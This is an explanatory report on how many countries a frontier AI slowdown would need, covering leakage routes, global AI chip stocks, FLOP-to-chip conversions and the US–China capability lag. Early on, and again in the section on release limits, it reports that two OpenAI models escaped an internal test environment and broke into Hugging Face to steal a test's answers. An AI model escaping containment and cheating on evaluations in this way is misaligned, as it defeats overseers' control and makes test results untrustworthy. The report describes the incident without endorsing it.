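# How many countries would have to take part for a slowdown of frontier AI to last

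## What would a frontier AI slowdown restrict, and how could it leak?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of training their successors. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, do this work. A slowdown would be any binding limit on its pace or scale, from a cap on the size of a training run to a full halt. People have proposed one since at least 2023, usually to give safety research and lawmaking time to catch up. A standard objection is leakage, which means that restricted development continues or starts in a place the restriction does not reach. The number of countries a slowdown needs depends on which non-participants (states that have not accepted the restrictions) could take up the work.

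### The letter and the three steps

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

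In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing everyone's AI development together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for a collective slowdown do not exist. The blogger thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the labs might prefer a slower race but each loses ground by slowing down alone.

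The signatories agreed on little beyond that. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was more hopeful. In a comment quoted by thezvi, he wrote that the United States and China seemed to be all one would need "to begin with", along with whichever other countries the two would obviously sway. He made this remark in a signing statement, though, and did not argue for it there.

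Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter he had signed. In this September essay he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, lasting access of the kind an employee has, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
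2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

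He added that the steps need not come strictly in that order. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the global step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", the US rules that keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers.

Those two aims are in tension. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes the CEO as wanting the democracies' lead over autocracies to stay as large as possible, and he thought an agreement on a worldwide pause unlikely. But Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not agree to any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. The early reaction fits Salib's view. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September essay an attempt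 to hold back China's AI and shut it out of global governance. President Trump also rejected the idea.

### What goes into a frontier model

A model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them through an enormous amount of arithmetic, first until the model predicts text well and then until it performs tasks well. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP.

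Developers need thousands of chips wired together in a data centre. They also need methods and data, which determine how much capability they get from each FLOP, and skilled people, who are scarce and carry many of the methods in their heads. Governments can control chips most easily, because chips are physical objects that officials can count and very few companies know how to make the most advanced ones. Methods and people are harder to control, because methods spread through published papers and conversation, and researchers can emigrate.

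Developers also use chips for experiments before the big training run and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research.

### Three things a slowdown could limit

The simplest restriction is a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run needs approval or is illegal. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for US rules works partly this way. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would face audits and disclosure requirements, and a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic expects the threshold to become outdated, because the computing power needed for a dangerous model will probably fall, and proposes to review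 it every year.

A slowdown could instead target the pace of automated AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point. The worry is a loop in which each generation builds the next faster than people can check it. In November Amodei proposed limiting the speed of this loop. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, for the first 60 to 90 days a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The economics blog Noahpinion considers whether to limit this kind of work at all the biggest question in the pacing debate. Such a limit would also be hard to enforce, because an outsider cannot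 easily tell which model wrote a company's code, whereas a training run above 10^26 FLOP fills a very large building for weeks.

Release is the third possible target and the one that has been restricted most in practice. By Nolan's account, US officials spent the early summer of 2026 restricting frontier models. Anthropic withdrew two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. A limit on release keeps a dangerous model from the public but lets the developer keep using it and train the next one. This gap is serious because one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype, which OpenAI says it never intended to release.

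For his wider pacing rule, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Regulators would block the training or deployment of a model above a certain level of capability unless safety had kept up. These thresholds target the capabilities people fear, but they are harder for a treaty inspector to verify. An inspector can estimate FLOP from chips and electricity but needs access inside the company to measure capability.

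### From FLOP to chips

Working out which countries could break a training threshold requires converting FLOP into chips. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that does about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so this estimate assumes 50% utilisation. Each chip then does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 4.3 × 10^19 a day. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 23,000 chip-days, equivalent to 1,000 chips running for 23 days.

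| Training run (FLOP) | H100 chip-days | Chips to finish in 23 days | Chips to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 23,000 | 1,000 | 260 |
| 10^25 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 2,600 |
| 10^26 | 2.3 million | 100,000 | 26,000 |
| 10^27 | 23 million | 1 million | 260,000 |

Newer chips are faster, so analysts express a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, where a chip with four times the computing power of an H100 counts as four. The table's figures are accurate to within about a factor of two. At 25% utilisation, they all double. They also leave out the experiments and failed runs that precede a successful one, so a country starting from scratch would need more than the table shows. The table also assumes that the chips are close enough together to work as one machine.

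### Four ways it could leak

**A rival is already close behind.** If the United States slows down alone, Chinese developers can carry on with the staff, chips and methods they already have. How soon this matters depends on how far behind they are, which is disputed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news item and so not the best authority, reports that Amodei said in November that US labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead through a pause of this kind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi puts the lead higher than Amodei does, particularly if it is judged by whether China would go on to push the frontier a long way by itself. Catching up is easier than leading because the follower already knows what works, so a rival that draws level with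 a paused frontier may not get far beyond it very quickly.

**A ban on new chip sales does not affect the chips already abroad**, which keep working for years. A company that cannot train at home could also get around the rule through remote access, which means renting AI chips in another country over the internet. Amodei's proposals for November include limits on China's remote access to data centres, which Diario TI lists alongside the export controls on chips.

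**Somebody makes new chips outside the agreement.** This is slow because only one or a few firms can perform some of the steps in making advanced chips. A country cut off from those firms would have to reproduce machinery that took decades to develop. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei backs restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment as well as chips. The equipment matters more the longer a slowdown has to last, since a country with its own factories can eventually replace and expand its stock of chips.

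**Cheaper methods need fewer chips.** Algorithmic efficiency improves as better training methods and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave the best-known demonstration in early 2025. Amodei accepted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it had come close to US models in some respects at lower cost, and argued that this made export controls more important. Such efficiency gains also make a slowdown harder to maintain, because a FLOP threshold that holds back a certain capability this year will be less effective at holding back that capability next year.

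Distillation and open-weight models make this worse. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the weaker developer some of the benefit of a training run it didn't pay for. In its scenarios for AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic asks US policymakers to disrupt what it calls China's distillation attacks, though it also has a commercial interest because it sells the sort of model that others copy. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters. Anyone with enough chips can run and modify it, and no later agreement can undo the release. Theft of unpublished parameters has the same effect.

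### Three ways a state can matter

A jurisdiction is a state or territory whose law governs a company, a factory or a data centre. States can matter to a slowdown in three capacities:

- **As home of developers.** The state can order a company to stop, wherever the company's chips are. This is the direct remedy for a rival close behind.
- **As controller of a chip-making step.** The state can refuse to let its firms sell chips, or the machines that make them, to non-participants. This works on future supply and has little hold over chips already delivered.
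- **As compute host**, a state with large AI data centres on its soil, whoever owns or rents them. It can inspect the building, or cut off its power, even when the company inside is foreign.

One training run can fall under several jurisdictions. If a US company rents a data centre in the Gulf with chips made in Taiwan, three governments have some power to stop the run. This overlap helps a slowdown, because one willing government among them may be enough. But a slowdown that covered only the countries with frontier developers would cover too few, because those developers could move their work to a country that has none.

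None of these powers does much about cheaper methods. A government can restrict what its own researchers publish, but it cannot stop people elsewhere from having the same ideas.

### Why the number depends on the length and the capability

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. The number of jurisdictions that would have to take part depends on the capability level and timing chosen.

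Suppose a non-participating state has 1,000 H100-equivalents in one data centre. By the conversion above, it could do a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days, 10^25 in about eight months, and 10^26 in a little over six years. If the capability to be held back currently takes 10^26 FLOP and the slowdown is meant to last one year, it can hold without this state. If training methods improve tenfold during the slowdown, the same capability takes 10^25 FLOP and the state is about eight months away from it. A slowdown that has to last much longer than that would need the state to take part. If the capability had taken only 10^24 FLOP from the start, the state's participation would have been necessary from the first month.

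The people calling for a slowdown want different lengths. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. He calls stopping altogether infeasible and undesirable. In reply to Part 2, thezvi wanted him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included "all relevant parties". A slowdown of a year or two might need very few participants, but an indefinite pause would have to include every state that could ever assemble enough chips, and more efficient methods keep reducing the number needed.

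Where to set the capability thresholds is even less settled. Amodei leaves them to a qualified agency and proposes no values. Until someone sets them, anyone estimating how many countries would have to take part has to use FLOP as a proxy for capability.

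## Where are the world's AI chips, and who controls them?

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and China has the next largest share. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18% or so went to all other states together. A lasting slowdown depends on whether any of those states has enough chips to take over the restricted work, and on which government could make the people using the chips stop.

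### Two ways to count by country

The import explorer relies on customs records. This works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Packaging is the late step in which a factory joins the finished silicon to its memory. Shipments from Taiwan therefore account for most of the world's supply, regardless of who designed the chips. Epoch adds an estimate of China's domestic production.

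Customs records have the advantage of not depending on what data centre owners choose to publish, but they are imprecise. Most trade data go no finer than six-digit product codes, which mix AI goods with others (Federal Reserve, 2026). An analyst who includes the code for laptops, for example, may overstate AI trade. Two countries can also record the same trade differently. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

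The American share of new computing power has been rising. It was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that repeats Epoch's yearly figures. The newsletter also gives China 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, because Chinese buyers depend on weaker chips. Counting chips without adjusting for their speed therefore overstates China's share of computing power.

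The older way to count AI chips by country is to collect reports of large AI clusters, check them, and add up their performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75% of the performance in its dataset was in the United States and 15% in China, and that Britain, Germany and Japan, all strong in traditional supercomputing, now play marginal roles. *Compute Power by Geography*, from the private site Visuals for Humans, is a weaker source. It uses 482 existing clusters in Epoch's data and gives 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China.

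A list of machines misses any cluster that nobody has reported, so the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures in its charts, which use Epoch's data, as lower bounds. Customs records would still include the imported chips in an unreported cluster. The two methods therefore have different sources of error, but their estimates agree to within a few percentage points on the American share and about five on China's. The estimates are not fully independent, though, because Epoch maintains both datasets.

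### Location, ownership and use

Counting chips by owner gives a different distribution. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips each vendor has delivered, mainly from the vendor's reported revenue, and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%.

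The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about 3% of the world stock. Adding the median raises the Chinese share to around 8%, closer to the share by location.

The five companies' 71% and the 72% located in the United States are similar shares but cover different sets of chips, because American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad and other firms own chips on American soil. Joint ventures also make the ownership figure less certain, since Epoch may credit a whole site to one technology company when outside investors own part of it.

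The companies that train the leading models often own hardly any chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five American developers used at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
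| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Google and Meta are the only companies on this list that are also among the five largest owners. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how a parent company splits its chips among its AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers.

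In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its chips for research and half for serving customers. A developer can move chips between these uses, so an inspector estimating what a country could train has to consider all of its chips.

Renting matters most for China's share. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. Its April estimate, made before it built a new model, was more than a third. It now estimates that the rented chips good enough for frontier training amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the rented share to reach 24% by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Counts by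 location assign all of these chips to the host country, usually Malaysia, while counts by owner assign them to the cloud company.

None of the three counts shows who could shut the chips down. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply-chain firms have their headquarters with where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither a firm's headquarters nor the location of its work is enough by itself to establish government control. For AI chips, the American government has the strongest position on both measures, because it can order American cloud companies to act wherever their data centres are. Beijing can give orders to a Chinese developer that rents chips in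 Malaysia, but it does not own the building or the chips and cannot inspect either without Malaysian consent.

### The states after the United States and China

Epoch AI put the world total of AI chips at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The remaining 18%, spread over every country outside the United States and China, would then be about 3 million H100-equivalents.

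Some widely repeated rankings give far larger numbers and put the United Arab Emirates second in the world. Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, on a Croatian technology site, repeats one from the company TRG Datacenters. In that ranking, ten countries have 496 large clusters with the combined computing power of 79 million H100s, 39.7 million of them in the United States. The 79 million figure is about five times the world total of January 2026, and a year of growth at the recent pace would bring that total only to about 39 million.

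It is easy to make the mistake of adding up Epoch's whole list of clusters, which includes planned sites as well as running ones, so that a campus announced for 2030 counts as if it were working today. The Gulf states then rank higher because they have announced a few enormous sites, and China ranks lower because its companies publish little about their plans. The Federal Reserve charted existing and planned clusters separately, and left China out of the planned chart for lack of information. When Visuals for Humans counted only existing clusters, China came second and all the states below it together held less than 12%.

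For individual states below the top two, imports and reported sites allow only rough figures:

| Place | H100-equivalents | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 to 11 million, January 2026 | A few points of world share either way; the world total is a minimum |
| China, on its own soil | 1.5 to 2 million, January 2026 | Wide: the smuggled part alone could be 0.3 or 1.6 million |
| All other states together | about 3 million, January 2026 | A remainder, so it absorbs the errors in both rows above |
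| Malaysia | at least 650,000, October 2026 | A minimum, from sites with probable Chinese tenants only |
| Indonesia | at least some tens of thousands, October 2026 | A minimum, on the same basis |
| Singapore, Thailand | large importers, no firm stock figure | Imports overstate the stock if chips move on to China |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | no firm figure for running sites | Published totals appear to include planned sites |
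| Britain, Germany, Japan | marginal shares in 2025 | The list misses unreported clusters |
| South Korea, France, India, Finland | in the top ten of the TRG ranking | That ranking appears to include planned sites |

The first three rows apply the import shares to the January total. Those shares run to June 2026, so the American figure is slightly too high. The Malaysian and Indonesian rows come from ChinaTalk's reading of Epoch's site data. Sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch links to Chinese tenants. American companies also have data centres in Malaysia, so the country's true total is higher.

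Singapore and Thailand are harder to classify. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former US security official, ranked Singapore third among the world's importers of AI chips, with Malaysia and Thailand just behind it and Indonesia eighth. He was comparing imports with the size of each economy, and it is unclear whether he ranked the countries by that ratio or by total imports. He also called the region a smuggling hub.

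These margins matter because a training run needs such a small share of the world's chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP can be finished in 90 days with 26,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.2% of the January stock. If ten states split the remaining 3 million evenly, each would have more than ten times that many. A national share rounded to the nearest percent cannot show whether a state has enough chips for such a run.

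The state would also need a large enough single site. Even China's sites are small by American standards. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

### How fast the stock is growing

The world's AI computing capacity grew by about 3.3 times a year from 2022, according to January 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Growth has slowed a little since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives an increase of 2.6 times over a year, which the Russian trade report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) dates from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, capacity doubles in just under nine months. The computing power sold each quarter has also doubled about every nine months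 since 2024.

A single company can now ship as much AI computing power in a quarter as a whole country has. Epoch estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as China had within its borders at the start of that year. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

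If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, more than 60% of it will always be less than a year old. A state that held 1% of the stock and stopped buying would hold about 0.15% two years later, but it could still train models of the same size until its chips wore out. If it could exceed a fixed training threshold before, it still could, so a state's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to whether a slowdown needs its participation.

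The figures above also understate how much more work newer chips can do when they run models rather than train them. The figures are in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by peak 8-bit arithmetic and leave out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Using an index that includes both, Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the same year that its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. A limit on automated AI research would have to account for the faster growth, because that research consists largely of running agents. However, the index estimates performance from a model of the hardware, and when Epoch tested Nvidia's GB300 on one real AI model, it got about half the predicted output.

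### What the counts miss

Even the sales of ordinary chips are estimates. For Nvidia's H100 and H200 in the last quarter of 2023, Epoch's median is 422,000 units, with a 90% range from 356,000 to 501,000. Epoch can make this estimate because Nvidia regularly publishes financial reports. It has no revenue figures for Huawei's Ascend chips, and it warns in its notes against taking the ranges too literally. Vendors also book a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, weeks or months before the chips start work in a data centre, so the sales count includes chips that nobody can use yet. It excludes the vendors' unsold stock.

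The count also leaves out older chips. Epoch AI starts its Nvidia figures in 2022 and expects them to capture a very large majority of the existing stock. The omission hardly affects a world total, but a small state with a university or weather-service machine from before 2022 will appear to have fewer chips than it does.

Military and intelligence clusters are a more serious gap. Chips that an army buys through an ordinary supplier are counted in total sales and usually in the country's imports, but no list of sites will show where they are or what they do. The same is true of chips in data centres that Chinese companies build without announcing them. Epoch's survey of large data centres gives their locations but covers a minority of the world's computing power.

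For China, analysts have tried to get around the missing sites by estimating demand. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity, while another worked out how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train and serve their models. Working separately in spring 2026, both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, but they were confident only to within a factor of ten. The demand method can pick up an unreported data centre if it serves a public model, but it would miss a secret cluster training an unreleased model.

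## How long would a slowdown by the United States alone last?

If only American developers stopped training better models, Chinese companies would probably match them in about six months and later start to pass them. A milder slowdown could last longer, because the American lead would shrink more slowly. Both estimates depend on how far behind Chinese developers are and how much of their progress comes from copying American models.

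Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States pausing on its own "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, so a short estimate suits their case. But people with other aims give similar figures. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang gave six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

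### How far behind Chinese developers are

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The two figures cover different periods and different groups of models. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some are American, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

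The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave two Chinese open-weight models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated break-in to a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It treats the break-in results as weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks, and it warns against applying any of the results to other capabilities.

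The narrowing may not have lasted. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen, and its comparison did not show whether open-weight models would follow. The British institute and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, and found it significantly below the newest frontier models in hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on Epoch's own hacking index. Any such figure depends on the date of the test, since the lag grows after a big American release and shrinks as Chinese developers catch up.

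The published lags may also be too short, for two reasons. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to account for this. Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular tests, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that models trained on another model's outputs may be especially prone to this.

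By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says that the performance gap has "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. That percentage is a difference in scores, which does not convert easily into a lead in months. *United States vs China* (2026), from the market-news site Live Trading News, traces the figure to Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini about as often, by Epoch AI's account, and GPT-5-mini is quite a bit worse on some tests. A narrow margin in votes can therefore go with a substantial difference in capability.

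### From computing power to months

The Institute for Progress estimated the lead from computing power instead of test scores. ChinaTalk summarises its reasoning in three steps:

1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months.
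3. Distillation without permission recovers about 6.5 months of this for the Chinese labs, which leaves a lead of about 6.5 months.

A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each is worth a little over three months. Recovering 6.5 months is then like having four times as many chips. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho reached a similar view from different evidence. He guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold but does not close it.

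The estimate does not depend much on the figure of 16. Wang puts the American advantage in total capacity at about sevenfold, which by the same rule would give a lead of nine months before accounting for distillation. The third step is weaker because it relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Live Trading News reports that the institute used Epoch's index. If so, the institute's 6.5 months and Epoch's seven are not independent estimates.

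The ratio could also change if China pooled its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies, and that what matters is the computing power of a single project. In its scenario, China starts to concentrate its chips in one national project, which could let it catch up or take the lead.

### How much distillation helps

Distillation is often legitimate. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, used it to develop its open-weight model Olmo 3, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The developer chooses what to ask the stronger model and how often, so it can target particular skills. The dispute is about developers who use distillation on a large scale against the provider's terms. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Anthropic had reported three Chinese firms using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million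 exchanges. According to ChinaTalk, about 13 million of these came from one firm, MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself.

Ho's best evidence on how much distillation helps comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller Qwen models on the outputs of R1. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems and 62% on hard science questions, against 97% and 72% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% and 34%. Distillation can therefore transfer a narrow skill cheaply, but a small model loses much of the original's other ability. Ho adds that developers probably still have to do a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) themselves, which takes computing power.

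American companies now try to stop the copying by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious accounts. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's early evidence suggests distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. Anthropic still expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. In coding, users must also be able to see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, so a rival can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning.

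### Does a six-month lag give a six-month pause?

A six-month lag means the best Chinese model can do what the best American model could do six months ago. The length of a pause depends on how long a Chinese company would need to reach today's American level, which may not be six months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* also treats the time one country needs to match another's capabilities as the gap that matters.

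The two numbers are probably close until China draws level. During a pause, Chinese developers could still distil from the American models already on sale, read the published research, and buy last year's training data at a lower price. Copying can be quick. Ho notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, and that several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Even a developer that already knew the method would need perhaps three months for a new training run. If the American companies also kept their unreleased models private, Chinese developers would have further to go and nothing to copy for the last part of the gap.

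Once China had caught up, it would have to advance without American models and methods to follow. ChinaTalk estimates that without them China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If the pause started in January, a Chinese developer following American work would reach the January level in July or August. Relying on its own ideas and chips, it would have reached that level only in February or March of the following year, so it might not get far past it before then. On these numbers, the world's frontier would stay roughly where it was for about a year, although the American lead would last only about half as long.

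This calculation probably overstates the delay, because Chinese developers would keep the methods they had already copied, but their shortage of chips would slow them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. Chinese companies also may not be ready to lead. One Chinese AI figure, quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, said that they were expert at getting the most out of few chips but lacked the "risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". In written testimony for a House committee hearing, Chan described national programmes that aim mainly to put AI into factories, hospitals and government services. A government with those priorities might not rush to overtake paused American developers,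 though it could change its priorities once it had the chance to lead.

### A partial slowdown

If American progress instead continued at half its usual speed and Chinese progress did not change, the United States would lose half a month of lead every month, so a lead of 6.5 months would last 13 months. In general, a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − s) months, where s is the American speed as a fraction of its usual speed.

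| American progress | 4-month lead lasts | 6.5-month lead lasts | 9-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 4 months | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| Half speed | 8 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 16 months | 26 months | 36 months |

The four-month column uses Epoch's figure for open-weight models. The nine-month column adds ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models to Epoch's average of seven.

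The milder slowdowns last longer but do not gain more time. After 26 months at three-quarters speed, American developers are 6.5 months behind where they would have been, the same as after a full pause of 6.5 months. As long as Chinese progress stays the same, a slowdown by the United States alone can delay American progress by at most the length of its lead before China catches up.

Chinese progress would probably slow too, though, because there would be less to copy. *America First*, a post written after Kimi K3 came out, suggests that pacing American models might slow progress everywhere, even without a treaty. It calls this speculation and asks for someone to measure how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones. ChinaTalk claims only that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

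By a rough estimate from the Institute for Progress's figures, American developers would lose a little over three months of their lead if they halved their computing power, and 6.5 months if they cut it to a quarter. The larger loss would be the whole lead if distillation still recovered as much as before. Delaying releases might not shrink the lead at all, because if American labs held each model back for another six months, Chinese labs would also lose about six months of new models to learn from. But development inside the American companies would continue, as it would under any limit on releases.

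### The dispute over the cost

Amodei's plan assumes that companies in democratic countries can give up some speed without losing the lead. The numbers support this for mild measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of AI safety campaigners' concrete demands at perhaps 1% to 2%, against a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If that means a 2% loss of computing power, the lead would shrink by about three days under the rule of three months per doubling.

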